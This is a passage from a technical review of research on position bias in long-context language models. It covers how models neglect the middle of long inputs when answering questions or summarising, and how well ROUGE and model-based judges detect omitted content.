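The best-known evidence comes from QA. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the others were those a retriever had ranked as most relevant among the passages without it. Reordering the passages changed the position of the answer without changing anything else. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens in total), with no passages, and with only the passage containing the answer.

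| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |

GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was given no passages. Its accuracy forms a U when plotted against the answer's position. The size of the effect varied a lot between models, and Claude 1.3 lost only about four points when the answer was in the middle. Versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude with longer context windows had almost the same curves as the standard versions, so a larger window did not make the models better at using the middle of the input.

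The U-shape isn't universal. *HELMET* (2024) tested retrieval from inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best when the evidence was near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

Position bias is harder to measure in summaries than in question answering. A sentence in a summary may rephrase its source or combine several passages, and may share few words with them. There is also no obvious standard for comparison. In the QA experiment, an unbiased model would be equally accurate at every position, but a good summariser may be right to take half its content from the introduction if the auditor put the main findings there. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's selection with a human's, or move the important content and see whether the summary changes.

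### Tracing summaries to their sources

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) made the first large study of which parts of the input models use when they summarise, in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*. They tested six models with context windows of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens: Flan-UL2, two sizes of Llama-2, XGen-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. They used ten datasets, including GovReport and MultiNews but not QMSum.

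The summaries were scored on five measures. Three compare each summary with a reference summary: ROUGE-2, BERTScore (by similarity of meaning) and A3CU (by shared facts). The other two need no reference. SummaC estimates whether the source supports the summary, and GPT-3.5 rated each summary from 1 to 5.

To trace the content, Ravaut and colleagues first divided each source into 20 equal parts and located every occurrence of the summary's bigrams. The share of part $b$ is

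$$\text{share}_b = \frac{\text{occurrences of summary bigrams in part } b}{\text{occurrences of summary bigrams in the whole source}}$$

This measure counts every occurrence, so it doesn't automatically favour the beginning as Huang and colleagues' count of first appearances in GovReport does. In most of the datasets, bigrams from the human-written summaries were also more common near the start of the source. But the bias towards the start was much stronger in the models' summaries, and GovReport was one of the clearest cases. Truncation explains some of this, because Llama-2's 4,000-token window held little more than a third of an average GovReport document.

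The second method considered only the text that fitted in the model's context window. A program chose the source sentence whose words best matched the summary, measured by ROUGE-1. It then kept adding whichever sentence most improved the match until none did. Ravaut and colleagues divided the visible text into ten parts and counted the chosen sentences in each. The first and last tenths contained far more of them than the others, and on PubMed and a set of television scripts every model tested produced a U-shaped curve.

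The peak at the end is the more informative one. When a document is longer than the context window, the visible text stops at an arbitrary point, which differs between models. The last few hundred words before that point have no special importance, so the peak probably comes from the models rather than from how the documents are organised.

If a report states the same finding in its introduction and in a later chapter, neither method can show which passage a model used.

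Summaries also tended to score lower when the content of the reference summary came later in the source. On GovReport, the correlation between this position and ROUGE-2 was negative for all five models tested, ranging from -0.11 for the smaller Llama-2 to -0.59 for Mistral-7B. On MultiNews it ranged from -0.21 to -0.32. However, Ravaut and colleagues measured position in words from the start, so sources with later content are likely to be longer, and their length could explain some of the lower scores.

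### Replacing the middle articles

News articles can be reordered without making the input incoherent, which allows a more controlled test. Ravaut and colleagues used the 219 MultiNews clusters in their sample that had exactly five articles.

In one experiment, researchers kept the article most similar to the reference summary, added four articles from a different cluster, and put the original article in each of the five positions in turn. They labelled each article as relevant or irrelevant and told the model to summarise only the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when this article was in one of the three middle positions. GPT-3.5's summaries remained coherent, but they became less informative and contained more material that the article didn't support. This is good evidence of position bias because only the article's position changed. However, the task resembles the QA experiment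 more than ordinary summarisation, since the model has to find one labelled article and ignore the rest.

In a second experiment, the models received only the first and last articles of each cluster, or those two with three random articles between them. The table shows the ROUGE-2 scores and the share of the full-input score that each model kept, averaged over the five measures.

| Model | Kept with first and last only | Kept with random articles between | ROUGE-2, all five | ROUGE-2, first and last | ROUGE-2, random between |
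|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 91% | 78% | 10.8 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94% | 86% | 10.4 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| XGen-7B | 93% | 80% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 80% | 9.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 90% | 10.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 |

The averages understate the losses. BERTScore stayed above 97% of its original value even with random articles in the middle. Mistral-7B's average stayed at 100% only because its SummaC and GPT-3.5 scores rose when it had fewer articles, while its A3CU score, which counts shared facts, fell by 12%. On ROUGE-2 alone, the models kept 87 to 96% of their original scores with two articles and 69 to 83% with the random ones added.

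### Two explanations

Ravaut and colleagues conclude that models "largely ignore the middle" of their input. Another possible explanation is that the middle articles contained little the summary needed that wasn't already in the other two. Wolhandler and colleagues had found that two well-chosen articles can cover nearly all of a MultiNews summary. If the models ignored the middle, a better test would expose that weakness, but if the dataset or the scoring didn't require the middle, a model that read every word would gain little over one that skipped most of them.

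For MultiNews, the second experiment mostly supports the explanation based on the dataset. A model given only the first and last articles had no middle articles to ignore, and still kept most of its score. The experiment doesn't show that those two positions were special, because it didn't compare them with another pair, such as the second and fourth articles.

The random articles are also evidence that the models did not ignore the middle of the input. A model that ignored it should have done equally well with or without irrelevant articles between the two relevant ones. Adding them lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 91% to 78% and Mistral-7B's from 100% to 80%. The irrelevant text apparently ended up in the summaries or interfered with the models' use of the rest of the input. GPT-3.5's score fell by only three points, which could mean either that it overlooked the random articles or that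 it recognised them as irrelevant.

Results on GovReport give more support to the idea that the models have a weakness. Ravaut and colleagues cut GovReport documents and scientific papers at lengths from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. Scores levelled off or fell from about 4,000 tokens onwards, although GPT-3.5 seemed to improve until about 8,000. They conclude that windows above 4,000 tokens don't help open models with summarisation as researchers currently test it. But the version of BART that Huang and colleagues trained on GovReport kept improving up to 10,240 tokens, so the later pages must contain material that can raise the score. The plateau suggests that the models in 2023 couldn't use this material without special training. This is an inference, because the two sets of experiments used different models and prompts.

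On other kinds of text, comparing models with human summarisers helps to separate the explanations. In long Canadian legal cases, *ARC* (2025) found a strong U-shape in the models' summaries but not in the human-written ones. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) had models extract the evidence for query-focused summaries. Every model without extra training for the task neglected the middle of the input, while the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole input in all but one dataset. In these cases, the middle contained material that a human had thought worth including.

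Training on documents with their parts in shuffled order could reduce the bias in the second study, but it also made the evidence and citations worse.

Both explanations can hold for the same dataset. A model may have a bias against the middle of a document that barely lowers its score, because the same facts also appear near the start. A high score is then weak evidence that the model used the middle.

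### MiddleSum

To make the bias show up in scores, Ravaut and colleagues assembled MiddleSum, a set of 225 examples where the start of the source should be of little use. They took 50 examples each from GovReport, MultiNews, arXiv and PubMed, and 25 from the television scripts. In each, the earliest source sentence matched to the reference summary begins at least 1,200 words into the text. The models did noticeably worse on these examples than on random samples from the same datasets.

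The name MiddleSum is slightly misleading, because the rule excludes content at the start but not at the end. The examples are also unusually long. The GovReport documents average 13,309 words, compared with 8,363 in the test data they came from. At about 17,500 tokens, the average document is longer than even GPT-3.5 could accept. A model may therefore have missed important content because the input was truncated, not because of position bias.

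Ravaut and colleagues then tried hierarchical and incremental summarisation, with pieces of up to 1,500 words. The table gives ROUGE-2 scores for the two datasets that are also in LongBench.

| Model | GovReport, standard | GovReport, hierarchical | GovReport, incremental | MultiNews, standard | MultiNews, hierarchical | MultiNews, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.3 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
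| Llama-2-13B | 13.6 | 10.2 | 17.3 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| XGen-7B | 10.0 | 11.8 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.9 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 10.3 | 18.5 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

Incremental summarisation raised ROUGE-2 on GovReport for every model, probably in part because it let the models read text that their context windows would otherwise have cut off. It is less clear that the content improved, since the summaries from three of the five models, including GPT-3.5, shared fewer facts with the reference as measured by A3CU. On MultiNews, both methods lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and the two Llama-2 models. Llama-2's window held only about half of an average MultiNews example in the set, so reading the other half in pieces did more harm than good. That fits the explanation that the articles repeat one another.

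Over all 225 examples, hierarchical summarisation helped Mistral-7B most, raising its score from 7.2 to 10.8, but it lowered GPT-3.5's score from 12.3 to 8.6. Asking the models to pay attention to the middle section as well made little difference, except that XGen-7B gained about one point and Mistral-7B lost about one.

### Mistakes about the middle

A model may include material from the middle of a document but report it incorrectly. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) examines faithfulness, which is whether the source supports everything a summary says. Faithfulness is different from coverage, because a summary of the bridge report can be faithful without mentioning the faulty records.

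They separated the two by working out which document each sentence of a summary was about. Suppose that five articles have nothing in common and a summary contains one correct sentence about each. Scored against any single article, only one sentence in five has support, so the summary looks 20% faithful. Wan and colleagues instead assigned each sentence $s_j$ to the document $d_i$ that supported it best:

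$$a(j) = \arg\max_i M(d_i, s_j)$$

Here $M$ is the output of MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement. The faithfulness at position $i$ is the average of these best scores over the sentences assigned to document $i$. In the example, faithfulness is 100% for all five articles.

Wan and colleagues applied this to six datasets. They used 100 examples each from MultiNews, arXiv, PubMed and Multi-XScience (groups of related scientific abstracts), and divided each example into five articles or sections. DiverseSumm has ten news articles per example and SummHay has about 100 documents. Most of the summaries came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. On the four datasets with five parts per example, the models were generally less faithful to the middle parts than to the first or last. Results on the other two datasets were less regular, and on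 SummHay, Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to documents in the middle.

A reordering experiment gives weaker support for this pattern. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the same documents again, with those most similar to the reference summary at the start, in the middle or at the end.

| Dataset | Original order | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
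| arXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst place for important documents on MultiNews and Multi-XScience, but the best on arXiv and PubMed. Differences of two or three points, like those on MultiNews, may be due to chance, because the original order there was already random yet scored higher than all three arrangements. The only very large effect was on SummHay, where putting the important documents last instead of first raised faithfulness by 22 points. SummHay inputs average about 88,000 words, and *HELMET* also found that models favour text near the end of long inputs.

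The scoring adds further uncertainty. Wan and colleagues compared MiniCheck with human judgments on eight datasets, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 63.3% on average and 56.6% on MultiNews. A version based on GPT-4o did about as well, but when it received all the documents at once, its accuracy depended on their order.

None of the remedies tried on GPT-4o worked reliably. Telling it to focus on the middle documents made its summaries more faithful to them on two datasets, but on PubMed it was most faithful to the middle documents when told to focus on the top ones. Hierarchical and incremental summarisation did worse than the ordinary prompt on every dataset. With incremental updating, GPT-4o tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to concentrate on the last. Generating a summary for every possible document order and merging the results didn't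 help either. Some of the gains on MiddleSum may have come from giving models text they had previously been unable to see. That would help explain the contrast, because GPT-4o could already read all of these inputs.

### Changing the order and the content

Reviews of a film have no natural order, so shuffling them should not change how positive a summary is. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each film's reviews up to 100 times, summarised every version and estimated how positive each summary was. The estimates varied considerably between versions. Each film's reviews averaged only about 820 tokens in total, so the problem also occurs with short inputs.

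They also deleted between 10% and 100% of either the positive or the negative reviews of a film. The models' summaries changed too little in response, and their tone often shifted substantially only after a large change in the reviews.

With the original reviews, the share of positive reviews explained 81% of the variation in how positive GPT-4's summaries were, compared with 70% for the human-written ones. After the deletions, GPT-4's figure fell to 46%. DeYoung and colleagues speculate that this happened because the model had memorised the original summaries during training. A model that has learned a film's reputation in training can summarise the critics' opinion correctly without relying on the reviews. A summary that changes to match edited reviews is therefore better evidence that the model used them than a correct summary alone.

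The same problem arose with medical evidence. DeYoung and colleagues removed studies from 139 reviews to change the overall finding from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the correct finding in 53% of these cases, compared with 64% in the original data. The program used to identify the findings in the summaries was unreliable, agreeing with the statistical results for only 69% of human-written summaries.

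### Newer models

In question answering, position bias has become much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents on newer models, using 500 questions in each of four languages. They measured the gap between a model's best and worst positions:

$$\Delta = \max_k a_k - \min_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy with the answer at position $k$. In English, the gap was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. For GPT-3.5 in the 2023 experiment it was 22. A faint U-shape remained in most models, but it nearly disappeared in DeepSeek models that reasoned at length before answering.

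The newer test was probably easier, because its irrelevant documents were chosen at random rather than for their similarity to the question. But Liu and colleagues found a clear bias even with random passages, so the improvement is probably real. Training seems to be part of the reason. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that extra training on long texts made the model Hunyuan-A13B much better at retrieving statements from the middle of its input.

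A model that can find any one fact may still give too much weight to the first article it reads when it summarises. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model summarised every set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Its summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ significantly, so the summaries favoured the start but showed no U-shaped pattern. Position explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in BERTScore, and it had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or SummaC.

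*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also found only a slight preference for the start, in summaries of product reviews and news interviews. The summaries' average similarity was 0.83 to 0.86 to the beginning of the source and 0.82 to 0.84 to the middle. At most 8% of the summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by 5% or more. These averages don't account for where the important content was, so the actual bias could be stronger, or there could be none if the sources put their main points first.

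How a model writes also affects what such tests can detect. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote fluent summaries that scored low on coverage of human-written references, apparently because they were shorter and more abstract. Comparing one model's results across positions reduces this problem because the style and scoring stay the same. The same comparison would also be right for a long report. Ma's articles had at most 1,600 words each, so a slight preference for the first of three articles is weak evidence about whether a current model would overlook a chapter in the middle of a GovReport document.

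## Whether the scores detect missing content

A program can check a short answer, such as "214 inspectors", by looking for it in the model's output. That doesn't work for summaries, because two good ones may share few words. Any scoring rule therefore needs a criterion for what counts as the same content, and with a poor criterion, the score may not drop when a summary leaves something out.

The difficulty depends more on the length of the answer than on the task. Some answers in NarrativeQA are whole sentences, and matching words works badly there too. In *HELMET*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower F1 score on this dataset (16.2) than the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B (23.8) because Claude tended to add conversational text to its answers. When GPT-4o judged whether the answers were correct, Claude scored 43.3 and Llama 36.7.

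### A summary with a third of the facts missing

Suppose that the reference summary of the bridge report contains nine facts, three from each third of the report. One model paraphrases all nine.

| Part of the report | Reference | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| First third | Thousands of bridge inspections are overdue. | Bridges have missed thousands of inspections. |
| | The programme covers 40,000 bridges. | Some 40,000 bridges are in the scheme. |
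| | Rural bridges wait longest. | Delays are worst in the countryside. |
| Middle third | The agency lacks trained inspectors. | There are too few qualified inspectors. |
| | Low pay drives staff away. | Many employees leave for better wages. |
| | Training takes two years. | New inspectors need two years to qualify. |
| Last third | Faulty records hide part of the backlog. | Errors in the files conceal some missed inspections. |
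| | The auditor recommends a new database. | The report calls for a new database. |
| | The agency rejected one recommendation. | Officials refused to accept one proposal. |

Another model writes the first six sentences of the reference summary word for word and leaves out the last third of the report. It could do this without seeing the reference, because most of the wording in summaries like those in GovReport comes from the report.

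The F1 version of ROUGE-1 is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The reference has 47 words, each of which can match only once. The table also includes a paraphrase that stops after six facts.

| Summary | Facts covered | Words | Matching words | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of all nine facts | 100% | 59 | 18 | 0.34 |
| Copy of the first six | 67% | 29 | 29 | 0.76 |
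| Paraphrase of the first six | 67% | 38 | 13 | 0.31 |

The copy scores more than twice as high as the complete paraphrase. A 59-word paraphrase would have to match 41 of the 47 words in the reference to overtake it. ROUGE-L also scores the copy higher if each summary counts as one sequence. The copy still matches 29 words, and the paraphrase can match at most 18, since requiring the same order can only remove matches.

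ROUGE falls only from 0.34 to 0.31 when the paraphrase loses its last three facts. Copying the first six facts instead of paraphrasing them raises the score from 0.31 to 0.76. Real summaries of the same report share more names and technical terms than these do, so the example exaggerates the gap. It still shows why comparing two models with different writing styles is riskier than comparing one model with itself.

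### Automatic scores on government reports

Bai and colleagues list the use of ROUGE-L and F1 as a limitation of LongBench, because these scores may not reflect the quality of a response and may underrate models that write longer responses. They add that a language model could grade the responses instead, but it would cost more to run and have its own biases.

ROUGE-L can give similar scores to models that see very different amounts of a document. Llama2-7B-chat-4k could take in only about a third of an average GovReport document, yet it scored 27.3, or 93% of the 29.5 that GPT-3.5 scored with a window large enough for the whole document. It reached 89% of GPT-3.5's score on QMSum, but only 44% on Qasper and 49% on HotpotQA, which are both QA datasets. The summarisation scores may be close because the beginning and end of a report, which the model saw, contain nearly everything a summary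 needs, or because ROUGE-L barely registers what is missing. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

Huang and colleagues tried to check content more directly on GovReport with fill-in-the-blank questions. They used an existing metric, APES, which hides names, events, dates and numbers in the reference summary. A question-answering model reads the generated summary and fills in each blank, and a program counts the words each answer shares with the hidden phrase. A summary that omits the agency's refusal can't supply the answers about it, so in principle APES detects omissions.

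In practice, a correct answer can again receive no credit because its wording differs from the reference. In one example from a medical paper, the reference used "death rate" where both the source and the generated summary used "mortality". Huang and colleagues therefore wrote a variant, APES-src, which compares the answer with the one the same model gives after reading relevant sentences from the source. They tested both versions and FactCC, a model that estimates whether a source supports a summary, against human ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlations. A perfect metric would score 1 for informativeness and −1 for errors.

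| Human rating | FactCC | APES | APES-src |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, GovReport | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Informativeness, PubMed | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Errors, GovReport | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Errors, PubMed | −0.14 | −0.31 | −0.32 |

The best of the three explains about 4% of the variation in how informative people found the GovReport summaries, since the share explained is the square of the correlation. FactCC and APES-src are meant to find errors, so their weak relation to informativeness is less surprising than their weak relation to errors. FactCC also gave the model that read 5,120 tokens a lower score than the one that read 1,024 (57.0 against 58.9), although people had found fewer invented sentences in the 5,120-token model's summaries.

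The two human raters' agreement on informativeness was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which limits how closely any metric could match their ratings. They judged informativeness by comparing each summary with the reference, so their ratings also depend on what the reference's writer chose to include. The comparison of metrics shows how hard this judgment is to automate, but it doesn't measure ROUGE's performance because it leaves ROUGE out.

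Results for later metrics are mixed. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of them with human ratings on seven datasets, concentrating on evaluation without a reference summary. It used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a metric and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On 17 GovReport documents summarised by 12 systems, BERTScore had a τ of −0.46 for both accuracy and coverage, which means that, ignoring ties, it ranked about 73% of pairs in the opposite order to people. A version of SummaC had a τ of 0.58 for coverage.

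However, the coverage ratings for GovReport are a poor test for omissions. Three experts marked each sentence of a summary as relevant or not, and the rating is the average, so the copy that omits the last third of the bridge report would score 100%, because all six of its sentences are relevant. Nguyen and colleagues also collected ratings of 180 patent summaries, with people scoring coverage for each summary as a whole. In those ratings, the shorter summaries from BART and Pegasus often had high accuracy and low coverage. They contained nothing invented but left out essential claims, which checking faithfulness alone would not detect.

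### HELMET's scoring by claims

*HELMET*, released in 2024 and revised in 2025, was designed to score summaries better and to use much longer inputs. One of its two summarisation datasets consists of novels with the characters' names changed, which makes it harder for a model to rely on having seen the book in training. The other, Multi-LexSum, consists of civil rights lawsuits, each with several legal documents. The median input is 154,000 tokens for the novels and 90,000 for the lawsuits, compared with 12,000 for GovReport. *HELMET* shortens each input to five lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens by removing text from the end.

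The scoring has three parts. GPT-4o first breaks the reference summary into short claims and checks how many of them the model's summary supports, which gives recall $R$. It then checks how many sentences of the model's summary the reference supports, which gives precision $P$. Finally, it gives a fluency mark $f$ of 1 for coherent text and 0 for text that is incoherent, repetitive or incomplete. The score is

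$$\text{score} = f \times \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the judge made no mistakes, the complete paraphrase of the bridge report would score 100. The copy has perfect precision but a recall of six ninths, so it would score 80. This reverses ROUGE's order, and the missing third now lowers the copy's score by 20 points.

The new scoring also changed the order of real models. The table gives results with 128,000 tokens of input.

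| Model | Lawsuits, ROUGE-L | Lawsuits, claims | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |

On the novels, Llama-3.1-70B has the highest ROUGE-L score, and the tiny Llama-3.2-1B scores above Claude. On the claim-based score, Claude has more than nine times the small model's score. One output from a Mistral model repeated a single sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times. It would score 12.3 on ROUGE-L, over 70% of GPT-4o's average, but its claim-based score is 0 because its fluency mark is 0. The fluency mark also makes the low scores in the table harder to interpret, since a summary can score 0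 for repetition rather than missing content. GPT-4o judged the summaries, including its own, and still scored Gemini highest.

The difference matters most for the use of long documents when input length varies. These are GPT-4o's scores as it received more of each text.

| | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, ROUGE-L | 15.9 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
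| Novels, claims | 13.6 | 20.7 | 26.0 | 28.9 | 32.9 |
| Lawsuits, ROUGE-L | 22.2 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Lawsuits, claims | 43.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 53.5 |

With 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o saw about 5% of a median novel. When it could read most of the book, its claim-based score more than doubled, while ROUGE-L rose by only 1.1 points. Someone who looked only at ROUGE-L would conclude that the rest of the novel hardly mattered, so the scoring may explain at least some of the small effects of truncation in earlier experiments. Scores on the lawsuits depend less on the later text, since the first 8,000 tokens already earned 80% of the full score. Llama-3.1-8B scored 38.8 on the lawsuits at both the shortest and the longest length, so the benefit of extra text also depends on the model's ability to use it.

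GPT-4o's average on long-document QA also rose over the same lengths, from 41.8 to 59.3, so a rise with input length doesn't set summarisation apart. With the shortest inputs, the model scored 70% as high as with the longest in QA and 66% as high in summarisation. Part of the QA score comes from multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. But truncation that removes text without regard to the task would be expected to cause similar losses in both.

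To check GPT-4o's judgements, the designers compared them with their own on 10 summaries from each dataset, with five claims per summary. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For recall, κ was 0.76 on the novels and 0.72 on the lawsuits, and for precision it was 0.91 and 0.83. Most disagreements were over partly supported claims, where GPT-4o was more lenient than people. It tended to accept a summary that left out a detail such as a judge's name. The designers also read 105 claims that GPT-4o had extracted from 25 references and found no factual errors, though it had missed a possible key point in one reference. These results are good, but the sample is small, and they show how well GPT-4o matches claims rather than whether the score reflects how good a summary is.

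### How summarisation scores relate to QA and recall

If summarisation measures something that QA does not, some models should do well on one and badly on the other. *HELMET* tested 35 instruction-tuned models on both, with 128,000 tokens of input. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the same models. "Synthetic recall" means finding planted statements or values among similar ones. "QA with retrieved passages" means answering factual questions when the right passage is hidden among others selected by a retriever.

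| Tests compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Summarisation and long-document QA | 0.85 |
| Summarisation and synthetic recall | 0.85 |
| Long-document QA and synthetic recall | 0.82 |
| Summarisation and QA with retrieved passages | 0.89 |
| Summarisation and the simple needle-in-a-haystack test | 0.72 |
| Summarisation and learning a task from many examples | 0.38 |

The correlations don't support the designers' description of summarisation as a test of combining information across the whole input, an ability they call "orthogonal" to recalling facts. A model's rank on synthetic recall predicts its rank on summarisation about as well as its rank on QA does. Scores on the lawsuit summaries even correlate slightly more with scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, than with scores on the novel summaries (0.92 against 0.90). The novel summaries look more distinctive, correlating at 0.79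 with long-document QA.

The high correlations imply that, in a broad comparison, adding a summarisation score to a QA score changes the order of the models only a little, even with scoring that detects omissions. They don't prove that the two tasks need the same skills. High correlations are easy to get from a group that ranges from one-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, because the stronger models do better at nearly everything. Among models of similar strength, the rankings could differ a lot more.

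### What the judge reads

A judge that compares a summary with a reference has only a short text to read, but its scores depend on what the reference writer chose to include. If the writer left out the faulty records, a summary that includes them gains no recall and may lose precision. In a worked example from the instructions for *HELMET*'s judge, a model's summary mentions an argument that a city's curfews were too broad. The example counts the sentence as unsupported because the expert summary doesn't mention the argument, though it may well be in the court documents. This kind of precision measures agreement with the expert rather than faithfulness to the source.

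A judge that reads the source avoids this dependence, but it has to process the same long input as the model it is judging. If it overlooks the middle of the source, it will also miss omissions from the middle. Wan and colleagues found a related problem in a GPT-4o judge, whose accuracy changed with the order of the documents it received.

Noticing that a summary leaves out something important is harder for the judge than checking a statement the summary contains. The judge can often check a statement against a small part of the document, found by searching for the statement's words. Noticing an omission requires knowing what the whole document contains and how much each part matters, which is most of what writing the summary required.

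A checklist can turn much of the global part into local questions. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) used a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement, to score summaries of 100 civil rights cases of 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. A language model extracts each item's value from the tested model's summary and from an expert's, then compares the two. For 10 of the 12 models tested, precision was at least 10 points higher than recall. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3, so it left out more than it got wrong. Its combined score fell by about 10% between the shortest and the longest cases.

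When the researchers instead had models extract the checklist items from the documents piece by piece, recall was 28 points higher on average than in the top models' summaries. Models could therefore find the missing facts when they looked for them one at a time. The summaries may have omitted some facts simply for lack of space, since a list of extracted items can be longer.

No checklist covers every fact that a summary might include. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 checklist items, 6.8 on average, and had to score these facts separately. For the bridge report, a checklist written for audits would probably cover findings and recommendations, but not whether a bridge had collapsed.

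They also built a judge that searches the source case documents, reads up to 10,000 tokens at a time and records what it finds for each item. It used 36 to 54% fewer tokens than methods that process all the text, but it did worse than a model extracting the same items from the expert summary. So even with a list of what to look for, working from the source is harder. But an expert needs one to four hours to write each summary. SummHay avoids this choice by generating its documents from known points.

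### Agreement between judges and people

Several recent studies compared model judges of summaries with people and found fairly good agreement. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) reports κ values between 0.58 and 0.64 for GPT-4o on six qualities of summaries of long documents, including 0.63 for informativeness, but from only 15 samples. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, a model judge of coverage had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the average of three people on 240 items, just below the range of 0.72 to 0.78 for pairs of people. Those summaries were of videos, so the result may not carry over to reports.

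The highest figure comes from *CourtPressGER* (2025), in which models turned German court decisions into press releases. The judge's scores and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 in the direction one would hope for. This compares 10 system configurations by their averages, which is an easier test than judging single summaries. If a judge's mistakes are independent and typically amount to one point, the error in an average over 100 summaries is only about a tenth of a point:

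$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1$$

A judge can therefore rank systems well while being unreliable about any one summary.

Averaging removes only independent mistakes. If every system leaves out the middle of a report and the judge never detects the omission, the ranking may be correct while all the scores are too high. That would be a serious problem for a test of whole-document reading, and agreement on rankings can't reveal it.

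At least one comparison suggests that judges can notice a general lack of content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers and language models rated summaries for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Both groups found the models' summaries well written but less informative than the human-written references. However, the models used as judges were also among the systems being tested.

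Smaller judges seem less dependable on long texts. Nguyen and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which read the source but had no reference summary. On patents, where the input was only the abstract and claims, the judges' coverage ratings correlated perfectly with human ratings (τ = 1.0). On long documents, their performance was inconsistent, and their accuracy ratings had almost no correlation with people's. Stronger models may do better, but we would expect this pattern if a judge that reads the source has the same trouble with length as the model that wrote the summary.

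## The same models on local and global tasks

In *HELMET*, models ranked similarly on summarisation and QA, but either kind of task can be local or global. Several benchmarks instead sort tasks by how much of the text they need, and run the same models on local and global tasks. If models score lower on global tasks, those tasks are harder, but they may still require the same ability. It would be better evidence of a separate ability if the models' ranking changed, with some doing well on local tasks and badly on global ones.

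### Short and long dependency in LooGLE

*Can Long-Context Language Models Understand Long Contexts?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LooGLE, a benchmark of 776 documents that average more than 19,000 words. Its short-dependency tasks need evidence from one sentence or paragraph, while its long-dependency tasks need evidence from widely separated parts of the text.

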